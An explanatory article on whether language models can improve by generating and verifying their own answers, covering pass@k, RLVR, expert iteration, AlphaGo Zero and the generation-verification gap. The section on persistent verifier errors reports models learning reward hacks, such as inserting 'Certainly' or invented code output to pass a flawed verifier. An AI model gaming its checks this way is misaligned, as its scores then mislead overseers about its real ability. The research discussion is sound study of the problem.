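# Can AI systems improve themselves by generating and verifying their own solutions?

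## What is the argument that models can improve by generating and verifying their own answers?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text, mostly written by people. Developers then refine it with more human work, such as worked examples and judgements of its answers. Self-improvement is the proposal that a model can supply some of this training material itself. In a generate-and-verify loop, the model produces many candidate answers to a problem, a verifier picks out the good ones, developers train the model on those, and the cycle repeats.

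In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give two common reasons for having models generate and verify their own answers. Expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and human feedback may carry little information once a model matches the people who give it.

The usual argument is that a model can learn from its own output when a verifier selects the correct answers, although the output alone would teach it nothing new. If a model solves a problem in 20 of 100 attempts and a verifier finds those 20, the model can be trained on entirely correct solutions even though only a fifth of its attempts succeed.

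### Sampling, selecting and training

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and the same question can get a different answer each time. Training shifts this distribution by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities.

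The generator is the model when it produces candidate answers. For example, it might write fifty versions of a function that sorts a list. The verifier is whatever judges them, in this case perhaps a test suite that runs each version on a few lists and compares the results with the right order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to check answers automatically in other domains: proof assistants such as Lean for mathematics, a database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for games. An exact verifier is a program or answer key whose verdict is correct by construction, but only for the property it tests. A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, not that the formal statement captures what the mathematician had in mind.

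Research on this question often uses two measures of ability: pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 5% and its pass@50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Researchers do not know the true success rate, so they sample n answers, count the m correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is one minus the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) uses this standard estimator for programming problems.

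One of the two main ways to train on the verdicts is fine-tuning on selected answers, in which developers discard the answers that failed and train the model to reproduce the rest. With a school maths problem, they might sample 100 solutions, keep the 20 whose final number matches the answer key, and train on those. *SmolTulu* (2024) credits STaR, a 2022 method, with pioneering this kind of self-taught reasoning.

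The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for refining language models. The model receives a fixed reward α when its answer passes the check and 0 when it does not. The training algorithm then makes rewarded answers more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, so if three of eight attempts at an equation are right, probability moves towards those three and away from the other five. Training usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and a reference model. The divergence measures how far the model's distribution has moved, so subtracting it discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started.

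### The four premises

The argument for self-improvement then runs as follows.

1. The model sometimes answers better than it usually does.
2. A verifier can tell when it has done so.
3. Training on the selected answers makes them usual.
4. The improved model can repeat the process on harder problems.

The evidence that models sometimes do better than usual is strong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from public Python projects. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each. With repeated attempts, at least one was correct for 56% of the issues, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition, because the 56% counts an issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such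 test to identify the correct attempt.

More attempts also bring diminishing returns. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a reanalysis of the same samples (250 runs per issue), estimates that the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^−0.12, where k is the number of attempts, so ten times as many attempts would remove only about a quarter of the remaining failures. If a model has practically no chance of producing the right answer, a verifier has no correct answer to select. Comparisons of pass@k at very large k, before and after training, are the most direct evidence on where that limit lies.

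Whether a verifier can recognise good answers depends heavily on the task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks where checking is easier than solving and tasks where it is harder. A competition maths answer is trivial to check against an answer key, while fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a novel diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Checking against an answer key takes little work during training because somebody has already done the harder work of solving the problem, outside the training loop.

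Even program tests can be unreliable. *More Bang for the Buck* notes that for 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests do not always return the same result for the same answer. Two lines of research bear on this premise. One measures the generation-verification gap, which is how much average quality rises when a generator's outputs are reweighted by a verifier's scores, including when the model judges its own outputs. The other studies what happens when a stronger search exploits a verifier's mistakes.

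The least contested part of the argument, at least where the verifier is exact, is that training makes selected answers more common. *Tulu 3* reports that RLVR produced targeted gains on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while maintaining performance on other tasks. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) cites work by the Chinese company DeepSeek as showing that large-scale RLVR produces longer chains of reasoning and substantially better results on complex problems. Researchers dispute whether a rise in pass@1 means that the model has acquired a new ability or that it now reliably produces answers it used to produce only occasionally.

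The step from one round to many is the weakest. Early evidence of this came from ReST^EM, a Google DeepMind method that Jack Clark described as a form of "bootstrapping" in *Import AI 353*, his newsletter on AI research. In each round, the model generated answers, a check scored them 1 or 0, and the developers fine-tuned the original base model on the new data. Performance improved on MATH, a set of competition problems. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it improved at first but got worse after more rounds, which the developers attributed to overfitting (learning the particular training problems too closely). Clark also noted that the method needs a way of scoring answers and a moderately sized set of problems, which people have to collect for every new task. The premise therefore leaves open whether gains continue over many rounds and who or what supplies the harder problems.

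### From Sutton's essay to expert iteration

The idea that verification is the bottleneck is older than language models. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can build up knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He was criticizing the large hand-built knowledge bases of the time. People wrote down facts such as "birds have wings", but the system could not check them, so people had to find and repair every error. He thought such a system could never outgrow what its maintainers could understand.

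Sutton's partial counterexample was game programs. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, verified its choice of move by searching through the positions that could follow, but it did not verify the formula that scored those positions, which people had tuned by hand. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, went further and improved its own scoring formula from experience. The third thing to verify is the knowledge of what each action leads to. A programmer can write this down completely for chess, but it is much harder to do for a question like how long the drive to work will take. In a companion note, Sutton (2001) observed that "there is a book on the table" is easy to write but very complex to verify, because verifying it involves sight, touch and the experience of picking the book up.

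Sutton's principle states a necessary condition, but to improve, a system with a good verifier also needs a way to find better answers and a way to retain them. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, supplied both in an algorithm they named expert iteration. It has an apprentice, a neural network that picks a move immediately, and an expert, a slow tree search that explores the consequences of many moves. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself to produce positions, the expert works out a good move for each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search in the next round.

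Their experiments with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, show why this can go beyond imitation. A network trained to imitate a plain tree search was about level with it, winning 87 of 162 games. When such a network guided the search, the resulting player beat the plain search in 97% of games. The guided search took about twice as long, but the extra time cannot explain the result, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

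Anthony and colleagues also noted that in each round, the next apprentice can improve by at most the gap in strength between the current apprentice and the improved expert. How much of that gap it closes depends on how well it imitates the expert. After training from scratch, their program won 75.3% of games on a 9 × 9 board against MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion, with both programs using the same number of search iterations. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but they could not obtain it for a match.

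### AlphaGo Zero

The most famous case of the same idea is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that a DeepMind team developed independently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) describes the program, which starts with random weights and no record of human games.

The network takes in a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v, its estimate of who will win. A tree search then runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each simulation follows a path of moves, favouring those that have scored well so far and those that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into the score of every move along the path. The search then converts the number of visits to each move into a new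 set of probabilities, π. Because the search has looked ahead, π usually favours much stronger moves than p does.

The program plays both sides of the game in this way until it ends, and the rules determine the winner, z, as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. In symbols, it minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the weights and the last term keeps them small. The network thus learns to see at a glance what previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and so reaches better moves again. As a safeguard, a new network has to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it generates any training data.

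After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training. In this case at least, imitating people limited how well the network could play, and self-play went beyond that limit.

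A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without its search, the same network was rated 3,055. So even at the end of training, search found moves far better than the network's first choice, and the network still had something to imitate. The search was not an exact verifier, because it relied on the network's own estimates of who was ahead. The true results of millions of finished games corrected those estimates.

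### What Go supplies for free

Go has several advantages for such a program that most problems lack. Its rules are exact, so the program can compute the position that follows any sequence of moves without trying anything in the real world. The winner is certain, although the designers had to choose the scoring system carefully, because the scoring that people use is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their territories. Self-play also provides an opponent of matching strength that improves as the player does, so the problems get harder without anybody writing new ones.

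Even two players who move at random produce a game with a winner, so they have a result to learn from. But a language model with random weights would produce nonsense, and practically none of it would pass a proof checker or a test suite. Self-improvement loops for language models therefore start from a model that has already learned from human text.

Sutton does not accept that a model trained to imitate people is a good place to start. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that imitation lets a model get answers right some of the time, and that learning from experience can build on this. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be knowledge about something, and that a model that predicts text has no goal and therefore no standard for the right thing to say. He treated mathematics as different, because a system there can have the goal of finding a proof. In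 a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his former student Javed added that people still decide which machine-generated data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

An exact verifier largely answers Sutton's objection, because it supplies the missing standard. It is a weaker answer to Javed's, because someone still has to choose the problems and write the tests, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a test.

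### Three senses of self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" covers several things that are easily confused. Yang and colleagues use it for a model that repeatedly improves its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. They allow outside help, such as a separate verifier, as long as the loop runs automatically. Systems that fit this definition may differ in what exactly improves.

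Generating and verifying may improve only the answers a model gives at the time of use. A coding model that writes 250 fixes and submits one that passes the tests gives a better answer than it usually would, but the model itself is unchanged and has to repeat all that work for the next bug. The 2,130 Elo points that AlphaGo Zero gains from search are an improvement of this sort.

Generating and verifying answers may improve the model's weights. Fine-tuning on selected answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) both aim for this, and it happened when AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate its search. The gain lasts, and the model can produce the better answer in one attempt.

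A system may also improve the improvement procedure itself, meaning how it searches, trains and chooses its problems. AlphaGo Zero's loop was recursive in a limited sense, because each stronger network made the next search stronger, which improved the next batch of training data. But the program never redesigned its search algorithm, training objective or network architecture, which the researchers had chosen and which stayed fixed while it ran. A language model could in principle go further, because models can write and test the code that trains language models. This possibility connects the argument to the prospect of AI systems that do AI research.

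## When does a round of generating and selecting make a model better?

Suppose a model answers a maths problem correctly 20% of the time, and a verifier passes 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier passes 18 of the 20 right answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so about 43% of the answers that pass are right. A model that learned to imitate those answers would be more than twice as accurate on this problem as before, even though most of its training data would be wrong.

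*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out general conditions under which a round of generating and selecting improves a model. It covers the first three premises of the argument for self-improvement and gives a lower bound on the gain from one round.

### The generation-verification gap

The account starts with a utility function u(x, y), which gives the true quality of an answer y to a problem x. The expected utility J(f) of a model f is the average of u(x, y) over the problems in the task and the answers the model samples. For maths, u can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes J(f) the model's average pass@1. In the example, J(f) is 0.20.

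The loop usually has no access to u, so it relies on the scores û_g(x, y) of a verifier g. A weight function w turns each score into a weight of zero or more, which gives the reweighted distribution:

f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y))

In words, multiply the probability of each answer by its weight, then rescale so that the probabilities for each problem add up to 1. The generation-verification gap is the difference this makes to expected utility:

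gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In the example, the gap is 0.43 − 0.20, or about 23 percentage points. The gap depends on the generator as well as the verifier. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 0.23/0.80, or about 29%.

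*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap slightly differently. There, the gap is positive when an answer selected from n candidates is right more often than a single sampled answer. This definition also covers majority voting, which picks the most common answer without evaluating any answer individually.

### Filtering and reinforcement learning as weight functions

Both of the main training methods fit this scheme. Fine-tuning on selected answers, which Song and colleagues call rejection sampling, gives a weight of 1 to answers that score at least a threshold τ and 0 to the rest. This rule takes the example to 43%.

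Reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty uses w(s) = exp(s/β), where s is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. To see why, write f* for the distribution proportional to f · exp(û/β), and Z for the average of exp(û/β) over the model's answers. For any new model f′, the training objective is then

E[û] − β · KL(f′ ‖ f) = β log Z − β · KL(f′ ‖ f*)

The first term on the right does not depend on f′. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best f′ is f*.

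If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, passing answers get a weight of exp(1/β) and failing answers get a weight of 1. Accuracy in the example rises from 20% to 30% at β = 1 and to 37% at β = 0.5, and it approaches the filter's 43% as β approaches zero. The penalty thus controls how strongly the verdicts affect the model, but it adds no information to them.

### Three conditions and a bound

Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement: the generator's answers must vary in quality, the verifier's scores must be informative, and the trained model must closely match the reweighted distribution.

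A little algebra shows how the first two determine the gap. On a single problem, the reweighted average of u is E[w·u]/E[w], so

gap = E[w·u]/E[w] − E[u] = Cov(w, u)/E[w]

The gap is therefore positive exactly when better answers tend to get larger weights. For a pass/fail filter, let p be the share of right answers, a the chance that a right answer passes and b the chance that a wrong one does. The formula becomes

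gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

which in the example is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.42, or 0.229. The factor p(1 − p) measures the variation in the answers, and a − b measures how well the verifier separates right from wrong.

The variation has to be between attempts at the same problem. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four also has an average accuracy of 20%, but p(1 − p) is zero on every problem, so selection gains nothing. Selection also gains nothing if the program always picks the most likely next token, because every attempt at a problem is then identical.

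The third condition concerns training. Let ε be the largest difference in expected utility that training leaves between the new model f′ and the reweighted distribution. The total gain splits into two parts:

J(f′) − J(f) = [J(f′) − J(f[w(û_g)])] + [J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)]

The second bracket is the gap, and the first is no lower than −ε. It follows that

J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

If the trained model in the example ends up within 3 points of the reweighted distribution, it gains at least 20 points.

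Song and colleagues report that the update error ε is often small for large models, but it can include failures to generalise. Expected utility covers all problems of the relevant kind, whereas developers sample answers only for the problems they have collected, so a model that memorises the selected answers without getting better at new problems has a large update error. The overfitting that ReST^EM's developers suspected on programming problems would be an example.

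The measured gain can also exceed the gap, because a model may learn to put its final answer where the grading program looks for it, which raises its score without improving its mathematics. Song and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a better measure of self-improvement than the change in score after training.

### Limiting cases

An exact verifier passes no wrong answers, so b = 0 and the gap is 1 − p, the largest value possible. A perfect update would take the model from 20% to 100% on this problem in one round. This would hold even if the verifier wrongly rejected nine in ten right answers, as long as it passed no wrong ones, because the 2 of 100 attempts that survived would both be right. In a simulated classification task, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that training on machine-generated data filtered by a perfect verifier worked as well as training on clean data. Once a model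 always solves a problem, the gap on that problem is zero and further progress has to come from other problems.

If the verifier is no better than chance, a equals b and the gap is zero, however many answers the model generates. If it passes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, selection makes the model worse. For instance, if the example's rates were swapped, so that 30% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones passed, accuracy would fall from 20% to about 8%. A verifier this bad is still informative, and Song and colleagues point out that developers could use a small set of answers with known labels to correct the weighting. In this case, they could keep the answers the verifier rejects, 64% of which are right.

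In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same dividing line for GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. In their equations, accuracy rises when a > b, stays the same when a = b and falls when a < b. They then trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy on new problems changed direction at the predicted point.

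If the generator never produces a right answer, no weight function helps, because zero times any weight is zero. A noisy verifier is also much less useful when right answers are rare. If the model is right 1% of the time, the verifier in the example raises the share of right answers in the training data to only about 3%. The number of samples needed to find a rare right answer is a separate constraint.

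Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot reliably take a model beyond what it could already do. However, their equations treat each problem separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on easier problems might therefore make it possible for the model to answer a harder one correctly.

### Repeating the round

If the model perfectly imitates the solutions the verifier accepted and the process repeats, the result depends on whether the verifier makes the same mistakes again.

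Suppose first that the verifier's errors are independent, so that every check has the same 90% chance of passing a right answer and 30% chance of passing a wrong one. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.3 = 3. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, 9 to 4 and 27 to 4, or accuracies of 43%, 69% and 87% after one, two and three rounds. A single round that required every answer to pass three independent checks would also reach 87%. Repetition helps here because each round adds new evidence about which answers are right.

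Now suppose that the verifier always passes the same wrong answers and always fails the same right ones. The 18 right and 24 wrong answers that passed the first round all pass the second as well, so accuracy stays at 43%. The verifier's error rates on the original answers are the same as before, but the new model produces only answers that pass, so a and b are both 1 and the gap between them is zero.

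*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its setup, a curator repeatedly picks one of K samples, favouring those with a higher score on a fixed reward function, and each new model trains only on the picks. The models' distribution converges to the original one restricted to the top-scoring answers. The paper also shows that when K is very large, t rounds are equivalent to one round of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. In the example, these gentler rounds would give 30%, 37% and 40%, approaching the same 43% without passing it.

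Real verifiers probably make some errors of each kind. Suppose one wrong answer in ten always passes, the other wrong answers pass by chance 2 times in 9, and right answers still have a fresh 90% chance each time. In the first round, 30% of wrong answers pass, as before, but later rounds go differently:

| Rounds | Fresh errors | Fixed errors | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
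| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% | 58% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% | 62% |
| 10 | over 99% | 43% | 47% |

In the last column, accuracy rises at first as the loop removes wrong answers that had passed by luck. It then falls, because each right answer has a 10% chance of being rejected in every round, while some wrong answers always pass. By round 22, the model is less accurate than when it started. Whether repetition helps therefore depends on how often the verifier makes errors and on whether it makes the same ones every round.

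*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same process in systems where a small model trains on the answers a verifier accepts. The loop removes only the errors the verifier can detect.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found a similar pattern of early gains and later limits in linear regression, where the task is to estimate the coefficients that relate one quantity to others. Their verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. At first, filtering helps by reducing random error, but over many rounds the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model's estimate converges but not where it ends up, so lasting improvement requires a verifier whose own estimate is right.

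These results assume a fixed verifier. When a model judges its own answers, training changes the verifier too. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models this case by assuming that the gap between a model's abilities to verify and generate answers drives improvement in both, but that generation improves faster. Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks exponentially and both abilities level off. But the paper's main measure of ability is how much probability the model gives its answers, so a model can appear to improve by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

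### How persistent are real verifiers' errors?

Rad and colleagues' theory describes the verifier with only two error rates, so its errors are effectively drawn anew each time. They conclude that any verifier better than chance eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, only more slowly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested whether this holds when errors follow a pattern. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random verifier errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. When the verifier instead passed every answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to use the word and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and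 its accuracy fell almost to zero.

This is worse than staying at 43%. Once a trick earns full reward, the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the share of right answers can change. If the answers that use the trick also use a bad method to solve the problem, training makes that method more common too.

Consistent false rejections did much less damage. One model whose verifier rejected every answer in English learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. The overall error rate was also a poor predictor of the outcome. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

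Egashira and colleagues planted these errors, and ordinary ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied incomplete test suites of the kind developers use for code. Wrong programs that passed the tests became less common in one of three model families, and their share stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up with twice as much training. The flat results look more like the fixed-error case than the steady disappearance that the theory of fresh errors predicts.

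Verifiers' errors also tend to cluster on the same problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers to the same maths problem. Simple rule-based programs had checked the answers against an answer key. The programs' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of this correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others, an effect Xin did not separate out.

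The most direct evidence about language models as verifiers comes from a small test in which Song and colleagues had models judge each answer 64 times. The larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers, so when such a model misjudges an answer, asking it again will rarely help. A second verifier that makes different mistakes would help more, because it could catch errors the first one always misses.

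## Is verifying an answer easier than producing one for a language model?

Having a model select among its own answers helps only if it tends to rate correct answers above incorrect ones. Many researchers expect that it will, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. This expectation comes partly from everyday experience and partly from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need.

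### Problems that are quick to check

Complexity theorists study how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Roughly speaking, a problem belongs to the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. It belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP. A program can check a completed grid by reading each row, column and box once, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every large puzzle. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

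In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He thinks tasks suit training best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score. Other answers take about as much work to check as to produce, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers.

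Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, so few cases could count against the law. The law also doesn't specify what does the verifying, and a task that is easy for a program to verify may still be hard for a language model to verify.

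### What changes when the verifier is a language model

A program checks a sudoku by applying exact rules, but a language model checks it by producing more text and can make a mistake at any point.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that verifying a solution should still be easier than producing one. It describes reasoning as a network in which each point is a stage of an argument and each arrow is a valid inference. To solve a problem, the model has to find a route from the premises to the conclusion, whereas to verify a solution it only has to check the arrows on a given route.

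Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, so about 36% of its solutions are entirely correct. Suppose it also judges each step correctly 95% of the time when verifying, and passes a solution only if it finds no errors. It passes only 36% of the correct solutions, because it has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. But it passes less than 2% of the incorrect ones, so more than 90% of the solutions that pass are correct, compared with 36% before verification.

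This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes as a verifier are unrelated to its mistakes as a generator. If the model took a bad step because it has learned a false rule of algebra, it will probably apply the same rule when it checks that step. If it always accepted its own bad steps, wrong solutions would pass at least as often as right ones, and the gap would disappear. Experiments are needed to measure how much the two kinds of mistake overlap.

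### Measuring the gap on maths, trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven model families: three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5. The models were pretrained but not refined further. For each problem, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. In one method, the model labelled the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score was the probability it gave to "Correct". In another, it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. A third method compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

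On two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models (Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with half a billion weights, and Llama-2 with seven billion) had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they reasoned in writing first, but the gains were modest. In one comparison, Qwen-2 72B (72 billion weights) gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points with any single method and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three of them, which suggests that the methods caught partly different errors.

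The relative gap, which adjusts for how much room a model has left to improve, grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least for the more stable methods. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend, probably because larger models make fewer errors, and the errors they do make are harder to spot. The gap shrank when Song and colleagues paired the same verifier with a stronger generator, and it grew when they paired the same generator with a stronger verifier. A model that improves at both tasks therefore gets better at judging answers, but the mistakes it has to find are more subtle.

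Two further tasks show how poorly complexity theory predicts the result. One was Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The other was a set of 288 sudoku puzzles on 4 × 4 grids. For Qwen-2, the results were as follows, with gaps in percentage points and the trivia gaps measured by the labelling method:

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
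| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues expected the trivia result. A model can name a book's author only if it has learned who wrote the book, and without that knowledge it has little to check an answer against.

The sudoku results are more surprising. Selection nearly tripled the accuracy of the 72B model, from 8.8% to about 26%, but across all the families only the largest models gained, even though the rules for checking a grid are simple and the prompt explained how to apply them. Many of the same smaller models could improve on school maths, where the gap in difficulty between solving and checking seems smaller. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking maths and few of people checking sudoku, but they present this as an explanation after the fact.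 Complexity theory describes how work grows as grids get larger, so it has little bearing on a 4 × 4 puzzle, where it matters more whether the model can carry out the check without making mistakes.

### Repeating the loop with the model as verifier

Song and colleagues also trained four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion weights, on answers to school maths problems that the models themselves had approved, and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not keep improving for noticeably longer. When the 7B model used the labelling method, its gap was close to zero after one round.

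Training also made the answers less varied. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models became more reliable on their usual answers but lost some correct ones they had rarely produced. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to verify these rare answers as correct and so converged on wrong answers to some questions. This resembles the early plateau that a verifier with fixed errors produces.

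These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and limited each answer or verdict to 512 tokens. Newer models often reason for thousands of tokens, so the results are a poor guide to their abilities.

### Self-critique against exact verifiers

In Song and colleagues' work, the model judges the answers and a program selects among them. Another common design gives the model its own criticism and asks for a better answer. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this design with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available.

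The researchers chose tasks whose answers a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24, for example 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. The planning tasks involved rearranging stacks of blocks, and one version disguised the names of the objects and actions so that the model could not rely on familiar wording. These tasks have many possible answers, so a model is unlikely to improve just by avoiding answers it has already tried, as it can on a multiple-choice test.

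In one setup, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. This made performance worse in almost every domain, and more rounds made it worse still. When an exact verifier judged the solutions instead, performance improved substantially in every domain. The amount of detail in the feedback often made little difference, and most of the gain remained even when the system just repeated the original prompt, without feedback, until an answer passed.

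GPT-4's main problem was that it often rejected valid solutions. A filter can tolerate many false rejections, but in a revision loop each one makes the model replace a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that revising answers based on GPT-4's verdicts failed, but it doesn't show that the verdicts contained no information.

Stechly and colleagues argue more broadly that a language model's performance may depend on how closely a task resembles its training data, in which case the task's computational difficulty should hardly matter. The sudoku results partly fit this view, since the smaller models failed at a check that is trivial for a program. But the largest models of that period did gain a lot from checking.

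### Reasoning models check while they solve

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models are better at solving problems, but they do not necessarily gain more from judging their finished answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, logic puzzles, maths and general knowledge. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the generator's original accuracy.

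Verifier gain pools all the problems, so a verifier can also raise its score by accepting answers to easy problems and rejecting answers to hard ones. To test whether the measure reflected a real benefit, Lu and colleagues had 12 models generate answers until a verifier accepted one, with at most ten attempts per problem. They tried every pairing of generator and verifier, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

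Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from verifying their own answers, and that more accurate models did not gain more. The benefit was minimal for the reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. This seems to conflict with the finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining, but the gains were larger for older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Researchers suggest that reasoning models have already used their ability to verify by the time they answer. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that a useful check took place, but the difference is very large. If the explanation is right, a small gap between producing and verifying final answers doesn't necessarily mean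 that a model is bad at checking, because it may have already corrected the mistakes it could find.

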